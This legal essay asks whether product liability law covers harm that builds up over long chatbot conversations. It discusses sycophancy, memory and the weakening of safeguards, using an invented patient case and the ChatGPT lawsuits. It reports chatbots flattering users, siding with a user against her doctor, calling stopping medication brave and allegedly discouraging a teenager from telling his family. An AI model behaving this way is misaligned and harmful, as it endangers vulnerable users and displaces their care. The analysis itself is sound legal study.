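# Product liability for harm that builds up over long chatbot conversations

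## What conversational drift is and how product liability works

Product liability is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that lets people injured by a product recover money from the companies that made or sold it. American courts developed it for products like bottles, cars and power tools. Plaintiffs are now bringing product liability claims over chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer typed messages with text from a large language model. The suits are arriving quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, though not all of them concern long conversations.

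Product liability law fits long conversations badly. A person may talk with a chatbot for weeks and come to harm, yet someone who reads the whole log may not find a single message that caused it, because the replies became a little more agreeable each week and mentioned doctors a little less. Courts usually judge a product as it was when the seller sold it, which is before the harmful conversation began. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements that summarise American common law. Its 1998 Restatement on products, as reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, expressly requires that the defect exist "at the time of sale or distribution".

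Several parties might have to pay for such harm, including the developer that trained the model and the deployer, often the same company, that offers it to users in a product. Others are the user, who wrote half the messages, and sometimes a professional, such as a therapist, who recommended the product.

### How a chatbot drifts

Conversational drift is a gradual change in a chatbot's behaviour, over a long conversation or a series of them, away from how it would answer the same request at the start. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in its first reply has therefore not drifted. Researchers use a related term, multi-turn safety, for how well a model keeps to its safety rules over many exchanges. Developers cannot measure this with tests that consist of one question and one answer. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental health dialogues with language models, reaches the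 same conclusion.

The simplest cause of drift is the growing context. A model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, stay the same throughout a conversation, but its input changes. Each time the user writes, the software gives the model the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, and the model continues that text. At first, the text consists of the company's standing instructions and one question. After hundreds of messages, the instructions are a small part of a long document, about half of which the model wrote. Models tend to keep the tone and assumptions of the text they are continuing.

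*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured drift inside the model. Developers train a raw language model to play one character, a helpful and careful assistant, and the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how closely it keeps to that character. They then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with three openly downloadable models. The models stayed in character when the conversation was about code or editing. They moved well away from it when the simulated user worked through emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature, though nobody had set out to make them do so. In a separate test, models that had moved further away tended to give more harmful answers, but the link was only moderate. Distance alone doesn't show that a model is harmful, since one playing an angel is about as far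 from the assistant character as one playing a demon.

One of their results calls for some caution about the word "drift". The position of each reply depended mostly on the user's latest message, much more than on the position of the previous reply. What looks like a gradual change in the model may therefore partly be a change in what the user writes, as the conversation draws out more personal messages and each one shifts the next reply. Results from fifteen turns with a simulated user also may not hold over hundreds of messages with a real one.

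Another cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Training can instil it by accident. During reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's sample replies and adjusts the model towards the kind that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model validated people's doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to too much focus on short-term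 feedback.

Sycophancy in a single reply may be no more than a compliment, but in a long conversation each agreement becomes part of the text from which the model writes its next reply. To test the effect of that text, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for whatever they liked over two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice with and without those histories. Most of the models became more agreeable with the history, though GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even when given an artificial conversation that had nothing to do with the user.

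The largest increases in that study came from memory profiles, the short summaries of a user that many chatbots keep. In the memory systems that *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes, software extracts snippets from a conversation, stores them, retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a later chat and inserts them into the model's input. A new chat may therefore not be a fresh start, and the study found that memory systems may increase sycophancy from one session to the next. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

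Memory can also help, because a worrying request may look innocent when the model has no access to what the user wrote the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, temporary "safety summaries" that carry earlier warning signs into later chats.

None of these causes requires the user to want a bad answer. Some users do want one and write jailbreaks, which are messages designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Lu and colleagues found three patterns behind the failures in their case studies: a single jailbreak, a user who slowly escalates over a long conversation, and a conversation that goes wrong because of its content, without anyone steering it there. The distinction will matter in litigation because courts have long treated a person who deliberately defeats a machine's guard differently from one who uses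 the machine as its maker expected. Slow escalation will be hard to classify, since a distressed person who keeps returning to the same dark subject can look, in a log, rather like someone probing for a weakness. Still, drift in ordinary use is well documented. Common Sense Media (2025), a group that rates technology for families, tested chatbots in longer conversations meant to mirror how teenagers use them and found that the safety guardrails weakened over time.

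On 26 August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, a user who brings up suicide early on is properly referred to a crisis line, but much later in the exchange the same user might get a reply that the safeguards should have prevented. The statement gives no figure for how often this happens, and it describes the models of mid-2025. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. For a lawyer, the August statement is mainly evidence of what OpenAI knew and by when.

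### An invented conversation

In this invented case, Mara, an adult who takes prescribed medication for depression, uses a general-purpose chat app. One company, the deployer, runs the app and licenses the model from another, the developer. Before release, the developer tested the model almost entirely on single questions, and it did well. When Mara signs up, the app shows her a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes and does not replace medical care, and she taps past it. No clinician recommended the app or sees what she writes. She never tries to trick the chatbot. Over ten weeks, they exchange 400 messages in one thread, with Mara sending the odd-numbered ones.

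At message 19, Mara writes that her pills make her feel flat and asks whether she can just stop taking them. The chatbot gives a safe reply in message 20, telling her not to stop without talking to her doctor because stopping suddenly can be dangerous, and giving her a crisis line in case she feels worse. By message 200, Mara has complained about her doctor and her sister many times, and the chatbot has become less cautious and now takes her side. It assures her that she knows her own mind better than any doctor could and that she can always bring these things to the chat, and it doesn't suggest that she talk to anyone else.

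At message 389 she repeats the question from message 19 in nearly the same words. Message 390 is the harmful reply, in which the chatbot calls stopping a brave decision and says she need not tell anyone until she feels ready. She stops that night, and soon after message 400 an ambulance takes her to hospital in a severe psychiatric crisis. If she had asked the same question in a new chat with memory switched off, she would have received the advice in message 20.

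Message 390 is bad advice for anyone. But a stranger who got it from a chatbot with no earlier conversation might well have dismissed it, while Mara read it after 389 earlier messages.

### Negligence and strict liability

Mara could sue on either of two main theories. The first, negligence, concerns the company's conduct. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*, a model instruction that California judges read to juries, requires her to prove that the defendant designed, made or supplied the product, that it did so carelessly, that she was harmed, and that the carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. Her lawyers would ask why a developer that expected people to talk with its model for weeks had tested it on single questions.

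Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, regardless of how careful the maker was. The classic statement of the rule is the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman's wife gave him a combination power tool, which he later used as a lathe to turn a large piece of wood. He had worked on the piece several times without trouble before it flew out of the machine and struck him on the forehead. His experts testified that the maker had used inadequate set screws, so normal vibration let the part holding the wood creep away from it, and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident.

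Greenman's case went to the jury on two claims, negligence and breach of warranty. The warranty claim was that the manufacturer's brochure made untrue promises. The manufacturer objected that he had waited too long to give notice of that claim. The court held that the delay did not matter because a manufacturer is strictly liable when it puts an article on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect injures someone. Justice Traynor wrote that the purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of such injuries "rather than … the injured persons who are powerless to protect themselves".

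Like a chatbot that drifts, the lathe worked safely at first and failed after repeated use. The court did not treat the delay as a problem, because the screws were already inadequate when the machine left the factory and the vibration only exposed the fault. Harm that appears late can therefore still support a claim, but the plaintiff has to trace it to a feature the product already had when the defendant sold it.

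Two years after *Greenman*, the American Law Institute adopted the principle in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts, and most states followed. Section 402A makes a seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user", even if the seller has taken all possible care, provided the product reaches the user without substantial change. The section does little to define a defect, which the Institute tried to do in the Restatement (Third) of 1998. No Restatement binds a court until the court adopts it, so the rules still differ from state to state.

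### The three kinds of defect

The Restatement (Third) divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings or instructions.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a bottle. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI reprints, the owner of a nearly new pickup said that it lurched out of control when its rear axle assembly separated. The Texas Supreme Court overturned the verdict in his favor because the trial judge had not told the jurors that they must find a deviation from Ford's "specifications or planned output". The court also repeated that in Texas a product's failure alone does not usually prove a defect. A plaintiff has to identify the specific fault and rule out other causes.

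This category seems a poor fit for drift, since every user of an app, including Mara, talks to the same model. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025) leaves a little room for a claim, because it counts a product as defective if it differs from the manufacturer's design *or* from other typical units. A plaintiff could argue that a reply departs from the design when it breaks the developer's own written rules for its model. But every copy tends to break those rules in long conversations, and lawyers ordinarily call a danger common to every copy a design defect.

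Courts use two tests for design defects, and the choice between them can greatly affect the outcome. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in foreseeable use. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) extends this to foreseeable misuse. The test can help plaintiffs a great deal because, according to the instruction's notes, jurors rely on their own sense of what people expect, and the manufacturer cannot use experts to argue that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. What scientists knew at the time is also irrelevant, since only the consumer's expectations count.

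A judge must first decide, however, whether ordinary people can form minimum safety expectations about this product in the circumstances of this accident. Complexity alone does not rule out the test, because most people don't know how a car works but still expect it not to explode at a traffic light. They may have no settled expectation about the 390th message of a chat. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half of the states have eliminated or restricted the test.

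Those states have moved to the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, judged against feasible alternatives. In the simplest version, the expected harm is the probability of the injury multiplied by its gravity, and a design is defective if a safer one would have avoided more expected harm than it would have added in cost and lost usefulness. The Restatement (Third) includes this comparison in its definition by requiring a reasonable alternative design, which is a safer and practicable design that the seller could have used and whose omission left the product "not reasonably safe". Mara's lawyers would have to name one. A model trained on long conversations might qualify, as might a separate program that checks every fiftieth reply. The developer would respond with the cost of each and the number of harmless conversations it would spoil.

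This brings strict liability partway back to negligence, because asking whether the maker should have chosen another design is close to asking whether the maker was careful. Gabison and Xian (2025) note this resemblance in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. The effect is weaker in California, where a plaintiff may argue both tests as alternatives. Under the second test, she need only show that the design caused her injury in foreseeable use, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design was sound. In states that follow the Restatement (Third), the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

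The third category covers dangers that reasonable warnings or instructions could have reduced, and here the maker's knowledge does matter. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must show that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, at the time of sale. She must also show that ordinary consumers would not have recognised it and that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in her harm. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's statement of August 2025 establishes that the company knew of the risk by then. A plaintiff whose conversation ended that spring would need other evidence that the risk was known or knowable.

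### When was the sale?

All three definitions refer to the time of sale, which is hard to identify for a chatbot. Greenman's lathe did not change between 1955 and 1957. OpenAI says that it made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year, and that during the sycophancy episode it changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night and began restoring an older version on Monday. Someone in a ten-week conversation may talk to several versions without noticing. Courts could treat each update as a new distribution, which would keep the time-of-sale rule but move the date forward, or they could treat the whole arrangement as a continuing service. Gabison and Xian point out that software has features of both products and services, and that harm from a service usually leads to a negligence inquiry.

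The law does have some rules for what happens after a sale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has a separate chapter on sellers' liability that does not depend on a defect at the time of sale. In California, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), a company that learns of a danger after selling a product can be liable for carelessly failing to recall or retrofit it. A delay is harder to excuse for the developer of a hosted model, who can change every copy overnight without having to find each owner, as the maker of a lathe would.

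### Cause, misuse and shared fault

A plaintiff who proves a defect must also show that it caused the injury. California courts ask whether the defect was a substantial factor, which means it must have been more than a remote or trivial contributor to the harm but need not have been the only cause. Mara had depression before she opened the app, so a jury would have to decide how much the conversation contributed to her injury.

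The defendants would point to Mara's own conduct. Misuse defeats a strict liability claim in California only if the defendant proves that an unforeseeable abuse or alteration of the product was the sole cause of the injury. That is hard to prove, and confiding in a chatbot for ten weeks seems foreseeable. Lesser carelessness only reduces the award. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024), the defendant must prove that the plaintiff was negligent and that her negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. If the jury found Mara 20 per cent responsible, for tapping past the notice and stopping her pills without telling her doctor, she would recover 80 per cent of her damages.

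## The view that drift is a defect in design

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over long conversations argue that a chatbot whose replies get worse as a conversation goes on is working the way its maker built it. In Mara's case, the argument is that the developer trained a model to please her, the deployer gave her an endless thread to use it in, and neither company added anything to catch the decline in its replies. If those choices made message 390 likely, the companies should pay for the resulting harm, as the maker of Greenman's lathe had to pay for the harm caused by its inadequate screws.

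The policy behind this also comes from *Greenman*. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for applying product liability to social media, draws on that decision for the idea that manufacturers need an incentive to anticipate dangers and design safer products. Plaintiffs can add that only the developer can do this. Mara sees one conversation and has nothing to compare it with, while the developer can study many and change the model for everyone.

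### The Raine complaint

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC claim strict liability and negligence, each for both ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings, along with unfair competition and wrongful death. The Raines are also suing the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. No court has tested their account.

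According to the lawyers, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and asking whether he had a mental illness. ChatGPT allegedly validated his dark thoughts, when a trusted person might have urged him to get help. It told him that his brother knew only what Adam let him see, while it had seen everything and was still there. The lawyers allege that it later helped him plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family find out. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

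The lawyers link this to changes in the model's written rules. ChatGPT at first refused to answer questions about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced the refusal with instructions to give users a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage self-harm. On 12 February 2025, it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care. The lawyers conclude that Adam's death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case".

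Not all of this is drift. If OpenAI loosened the rules in February, ChatGPT would have been less restricted the next day even in a short new chat. The Raines don't need the distinction, because they can recover for any design defect that was a substantial factor in the death. But anyone who cites their case as an example of drift has to separate the effects of the lengthening conversation from those of the new rules. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If so, ChatGPT may have mixed safe replies with dangerous ones rather than becoming steadily less safe.

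### The coordinated cases

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits in California, for six adults and one teenager. Their central claim, according to Fortune (2025), is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Four of the seven users had died by suicide, and the other three are suing over harm to themselves. One of the four was Zane Shamblin, 23. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that he started by using the chatbot for homework help, and that over months of conversations it encouraged him to withdraw from other people. They allege a design defect under both of California's tests and name safer alternatives.

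The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counted four suits that allege negligence per se as well as product liability. Negligence per se is the theory that breaking a safety statute is careless in itself. The plaintiffs rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

Judge Stephen Murphy's order of 3 February (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026) coordinated these seven suits with the Raines' suit and four later ones, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Coordination puts related suits from different counties before one judge, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own case. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after long use of ChatGPT.

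The order froze the cases, including further proceedings on pleading challenges, until a trial judge took over. In such a challenge, the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every allegation were true. At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By early August, Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, and Microsoft was also a defendant (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

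In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group expects its new cases to join the coordinated proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

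No court appears to have ruled by then on whether the defect claims are legally sound. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a separate suit by Soelberg's estate, but the question was whether the federal court should defer to the state case (Daily Journal, 2026). The closest thing to a ruling on defect is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over another company's chatbot. According to Mondaq, the judge let design and warning claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits of those claims.

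### Which features would cause drift

The petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted lists five features as sources of harmful dependency, and the Raines' lawyers describe them in almost the same words. The features are a persistent memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner that conveys empathy, heightened sycophancy, "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement", and availability at all hours. The Raines' lawyers also object that ChatGPT continued conversations it should have ended.

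Plaintiffs have a legal reason to challenge specific features instead of the chatbot as a whole. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), courts considering whether software is a product have asked whether the particular feature works like an ordinary product component.

Only some of these features would make a chatbot's answers change. Sycophancy is the clearest case because it reinforces itself, and memory can carry the effect into a new chat. A humanlike manner probably works less directly. A warm tone at message 20 invites the kind of emotional messages that drew models out of character in the tests by Lu and colleagues, but it doesn't by itself make message 390 worse.

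Prompts to keep talking and round-the-clock availability only prolong use, which gives drift more time to develop. They would do little harm if the chatbot's late replies were as careful as its early ones, and crisis lines are also open all night. A plaintiff who relied on these features alone would have trouble, since most people like products that they want to keep using. The features matter more in combination with sycophancy and memory, which affect how quickly the replies get worse as a conversation continues.

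A chatbot that fails to end a dangerous conversation is missing a safeguard, like a saw without a guard. That failure doesn't change the replies either. An instruction never to quit the conversation, if OpenAI gave one, is more than a missing safeguard, because it keeps the model replying when its replies may be least reliable.

### California's two tests

California's rules for design defects come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a case about a high-lift loader, a machine similar to a forklift for rough ground. Ray Barker, an inexperienced substitute operator, was lifting lumber on a slope when the load shifted. He scrambled out, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising legs and a protective canopy, among other things. The trial judge told jurors to decide whether the design was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use,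 and they found for the defendants. The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment because that instruction required Barker to prove too much.

In its place, the court adopted the consumer expectations and risk-utility tests as alternatives. For the risk-utility test, the court required manufacturers to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks, because they hold most of the technical evidence.

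*Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994) narrowed the consumer expectations test. In a collision, a front wheel of Terri Soule's Camaro broke loose and crushed the car's floor into her feet, breaking her ankles. The court held that the trial judge should not have let jurors rely on consumer expectations, because ordinary drivers do not know how a car's frame should behave in a crash of that kind. It still upheld her award because the error had probably not affected the verdict.

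After *Soule*, Mara's lawyers would want to argue only that a user who has read in message 20 that stopping her pills suddenly can be dangerous doesn't expect the same app to call stopping brave in message 390. Jurors can see that without engineering knowledge, and the expectation comes from the app's own warning. The developer would reply that few jurors have ever sent 200 messages to a chatbot in one thread, and that how a language model should behave at the end of such a thread is arguably as obscure as how a car frame should bend.

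The lawyers seem to have the stronger argument about message 390. According to the petition in the coordinated cases, OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so chatbots are an everyday product even if very long threads are unusual. The lawyers' argument would be weaker for the replies around message 200, in which the chatbot takes Mara's side against her doctor and her sister, because plenty of people expect a friendly chatbot to do that. The consumer expectations test therefore suits the harmful reply but probably not the gradual change that led up to it.

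That change fits better under the risk-benefit test. Once Mara had shown that the design caused her injury, the developer would have to justify the design under the *Barker* factors, which are how serious the danger was, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would cost, and what disadvantages it would have for the product and its users.

The burden of proof could decide the issue of likelihood. Outsiders can't easily find out how often a 400-message conversation ends in dangerous advice, and OpenAI gave no figure when it acknowledged in August 2025 that long conversations can weaken its safeguards. This lack of data hurts the plaintiff in a state that follows the Restatement (Third), where she has the burden of proof. In California the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so Mara wins if jurors find the evidence evenly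 balanced. *Barker* also lets jurors judge the design in hindsight, so the developer would have a weak defence if it argued that nobody had thought of testing the model on 400 messages before release.

Her best evidence of feasibility is message 20, in which the same product gave the right answer. Plaintiffs can also point to safeguards that a company already uses elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the Raines argued in their original complaint that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The comparison is limited because a request for a song's lyrics is easier to recognise than a slow change of tone.

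California law doesn't require Mara to name an alternative design, but her lawyers would surely offer one, and it would have to be able to have helped her. Suppose they proposed a program that checks every fiftieth reply. It would have checked messages 100, 200, 300 and 400 but not message 390, so it could have protected her only by catching the change of tone at message 200 or 300 and correcting it.

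Developers will probably do best on the last factor, the disadvantages of a safer design. Ending a conversation with someone in distress may leave that person alone, and there is a reasonable argument for letting people feel heard instead of flatly refusing them. Clinicians may well make that argument to the jurors in *Raine*. This factor is easier for the plaintiff in Mara's case, because a safer chatbot only had to repeat the advice in message 20, without ending the conversation or refusing anything.

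### Tracing a reply to the design

Before the developer has to prove its case, Mara has to connect her injury to the design, and here developers can raise an objection that a lathe maker can't. As National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) presents the objection, nobody can trace a chatbot's output to any specific programming. No engineer wrote the model's weights one by one, and nobody can identify the ones that produced message 390.

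Some of what plaintiffs complain about is still easy to trace. A standing instruction never to quit the conversation is something that somebody wrote, and engineers can switch memory off. When experts can't find the cause by inspecting the system, they can run experiments. Suppose that Mara's experts put her question to the model 200 times in a new chat and get the dangerous answer twice. They then put it 200 times at the end of her own thread and get that answer 120 times. They still can't point to a line of code, but they have shown that the earlier conversation raised the rate from 1 per cent to 60 per cent. They could repeat the test with memory off, or with a version that the developer had trained to be less agreeable, to see how far the rate falls.

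This answer seems sufficient for a case like Mara's. In *Greenman*, too, the experts explained the accident by a general weakness, and nobody had to reconstruct each movement of the wood. But the test requires the version that Mara used, which the developer may have retired by the time of trial, so her lawyers would have to demand early that the company preserve it. Mara also happened to ask the same question twice, and most real logs won't allow such a clean comparison. The developer can then say that the replies changed because the user's messages did.

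### Why plaintiffs don't call it a manufacturing defect

A manufacturing defect would be easier to prove in some respects, because the plaintiff would only have to show that the thing that hurt her came out wrong. She wouldn't have to argue about risks and benefits or persuade a judge that consumers have settled expectations. Mara has an argument under each half of California's definition. Message 390 departs from the design if the developer has written rules against dangerous medical advice. And if each reply counts as a unit, message 390 differs from another unit, message 20.

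Comparing the two replies does little to help the plaintiff, because the developer built the model to answer in light of the whole conversation and never intended replies to match after different conversations. Her argument from the written rules is better. The usual response is that every copy has the same tendency, but this doesn't fully answer the argument, because a factory can spoil a whole batch of bottles, and then every bottle in the batch has a manufacturing defect. A plaintiff could describe GPT-4o's sycophantic update of April 2025 as a spoiled batch, since OpenAI had not wanted the model to behave that way.

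A manufacturing defect is a departure from a specification of the product itself, such as the thickness of its glass. A model's written rules instead describe how its maker wants it to behave. If failing to meet that kind of goal were a manufacturing defect, every design defect would be one too. A car design prone to rollovers would count, for example, because no carmaker wants its cars to roll over. The developer also chose the training method, tested the resulting model and decided to release it, so the model is the developer's design even if it falls short of what the developer wanted.

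The Raines' lawyers evidently take this view. Their two strict liability claims concern design and warnings, and they allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that one copy was made incorrectly. The manufacturing theory may still be useful when something breaks for a single user. If the developer ran a crisis detector on every thread and a server fault turned it off for Mara's, her product would differ from everyone else's.

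### A product with no single moment of sale

Jurors need to know which design they are judging, but a developer may change its model every few weeks. Plaintiffs have tried to settle this by naming a model. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* names GPT-4o as the allegedly defective product in the coordinated cases, and the Raines' lawyers date its launch to May 2024. But OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, so the name doesn't identify a single design.

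Plaintiffs have a better answer, based on the reason for the time-of-sale rule. Courts judge a product as it was when it left the seller so that the seller isn't held liable for later wear, bad repairs or alterations by others. A hosted model never leaves the developer's control. Each reply comes from whatever version the developer is running at the time, so the natural date for judging the product is the date of message 390, and the company's records should show which version produced it.

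An update in the middle of a conversation makes this harder. Suppose the developer replaced Mara's model in week six. The new version might do well in new chats and give the harmful reply only because it was continuing a thread in which the old version had sided with her for weeks. The developer could then argue that neither version was defective, since the old one never gave the harmful advice and the new one would never have begun siding with her. This argument is weak if one company supplied both versions, because it knew the new model would take over old threads and could have tested it on them. The argument would be fairer from a second developer whose model the deployer had swapped in partway through the conversation.

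Developers might also rely on the requirement in section 402A that a product reach the user without substantial change. They could argue that Mara wrote half of the thread and, by message 389, had made the chatbot into something they never sold. But people buy chatbots to type into them, so typing is ordinary use even when it changes the chatbot's behaviour, and Mara altered nothing that the developer had expected her to leave alone.

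Frequent updates can help plaintiffs. When a company fixes its product after someone is hurt, the fix is evidence that a safer design was possible. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court of California let plaintiffs use such evidence in strict liability cases, although California bars it as proof of negligence. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars it as proof of either negligence or a design defect, but a judge may admit it if the company disputes that the fix was feasible. Jurors in the coordinated cases might therefore hear about the improvements for long conversations that OpenAI announced in October 2025, while a federal judge kept the same evidence from jurors in the suit by Soelberg's estate.

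## The view that drift calls for warnings, and whether warnings can work

Plaintiffs can win by showing that the maker failed to warn of a danger, even if they can't show that the design was defective. The maker of a prescription drug cannot remove every side effect, and any saw that cuts wood can also cut fingers. Makers of such products must disclose the danger so that the person who faces it can decide whether to accept it.

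Chatbots arguably belong in the same group. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the risk is known. The risk is hard to remove because a model must take a long conversation as input to follow it, and that input changes its replies. An informed user can easily avoid it. Mara would have received the safe advice again if she had asked her question in a new chat with memory switched off. A one-sentence warning to do that with medical questions might have kept her out of hospital, with almost no burden on people who enjoy long conversations without harm.

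Another argument for warnings is that they respect the user. The California Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991) that people must have the option to avoid a product or use it in a way that minimises the danger. An adult who knows that a chatbot tends to agree with her may still want to keep talking to it.

### What the duty requires

The Judicial Council of California's instruction on failure to warn has seven elements. Mara would have to prove, among other things, that the product had a known or knowable risk that ordinary consumers would have missed, that the risk presented a substantial danger in foreseeable use or misuse, that the defendant did not warn of it adequately, and that this failure was linked to her harm.

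*Anderson* settled that a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk could have been known when it sold the product. Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, near people who were removing and installing insulation, and he alleged that asbestos had given him lung disease. The court held that the manufacturers could offer evidence that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products, because a company that had to warn of unknowable risks would become the insurer of everyone who used its product.

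The test is what scientists knew, whatever the company believed. The majority gave the example of a manufacturer whose own tests contradict those of other scientists. Such a manufacturer may be acting reasonably when it gives no warning, so a negligence claim might fail, but it is still strictly liable if the scientific community knew of the danger. A developer that tested its model only on single questions and found nothing wrong could be in the same position. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the distinction between negligence and strict liability often made little difference in practice, since both claims depend on knowledge of some kind.

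Much then depends on how the parties describe the risk. A plaintiff whose conversation ended in the spring of 2025 would describe it broadly, as a tendency to flatter and validate users, because OpenAI discussed that tendency publicly when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. OpenAI would describe it more narrowly, as safety advice getting worse after hundreds of messages, a problem it did not acknowledge until August.

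Developers may also be able to cite some scientific disagreement. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, by Tappin, discusses a study in the journal *Science*, which reported that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, and that this made users surer they were right in a personal conflict. Tappin cautions that whether chatbots do harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. That is a fair point about chatbots overall, but it doesn't remove the duty to warn, because a drug that does more good than harm still needs a list of side effects.

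A company need not warn of obvious dangers, and many people know that chatbots flatter them and make mistakes. Fewer know that a chatbot that answered a question correctly in March may answer it wrongly in May because of the conversation in between. Jurors usually decide whether a warning was adequate, and the California Supreme Court has noted that a company could otherwise escape liability with warnings so broad that they are "practically useless".

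Mara would also have to prove that a better warning would have made a difference. Some states help plaintiffs with a "heeding presumption". Jacobson (2022) explains in *Are My Warnings Enough?* that once the plaintiff introduces evidence that a warning was inadequate, the court presumes she would have followed an adequate one. The developer would try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that Mara tapped past the notice it did show her.

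In *Fixing Failure to Warn*, Twerski and Henderson (2015) argue that most courts make failure-to-warn claims too easy for plaintiffs. The two professors, who drafted the Restatement (Third), now think a plaintiff should have to write out a "reasonable alternative warning" and prove how it would have prevented or reduced her injury. Chatbot cases give their proposal some support. "The chatbot may be wrong" probably wouldn't have helped Mara, while "ask medical questions in a new chat" might have, and a jury can't tell which warning is at issue until her lawyers write it out.

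### Warnings after the sale

A developer may learn of a danger only after people have started using its product. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes Henderson and Twerski, who call the duty to warn after a sale a "monster duty" whose mere mention makes people from industry turn pale.

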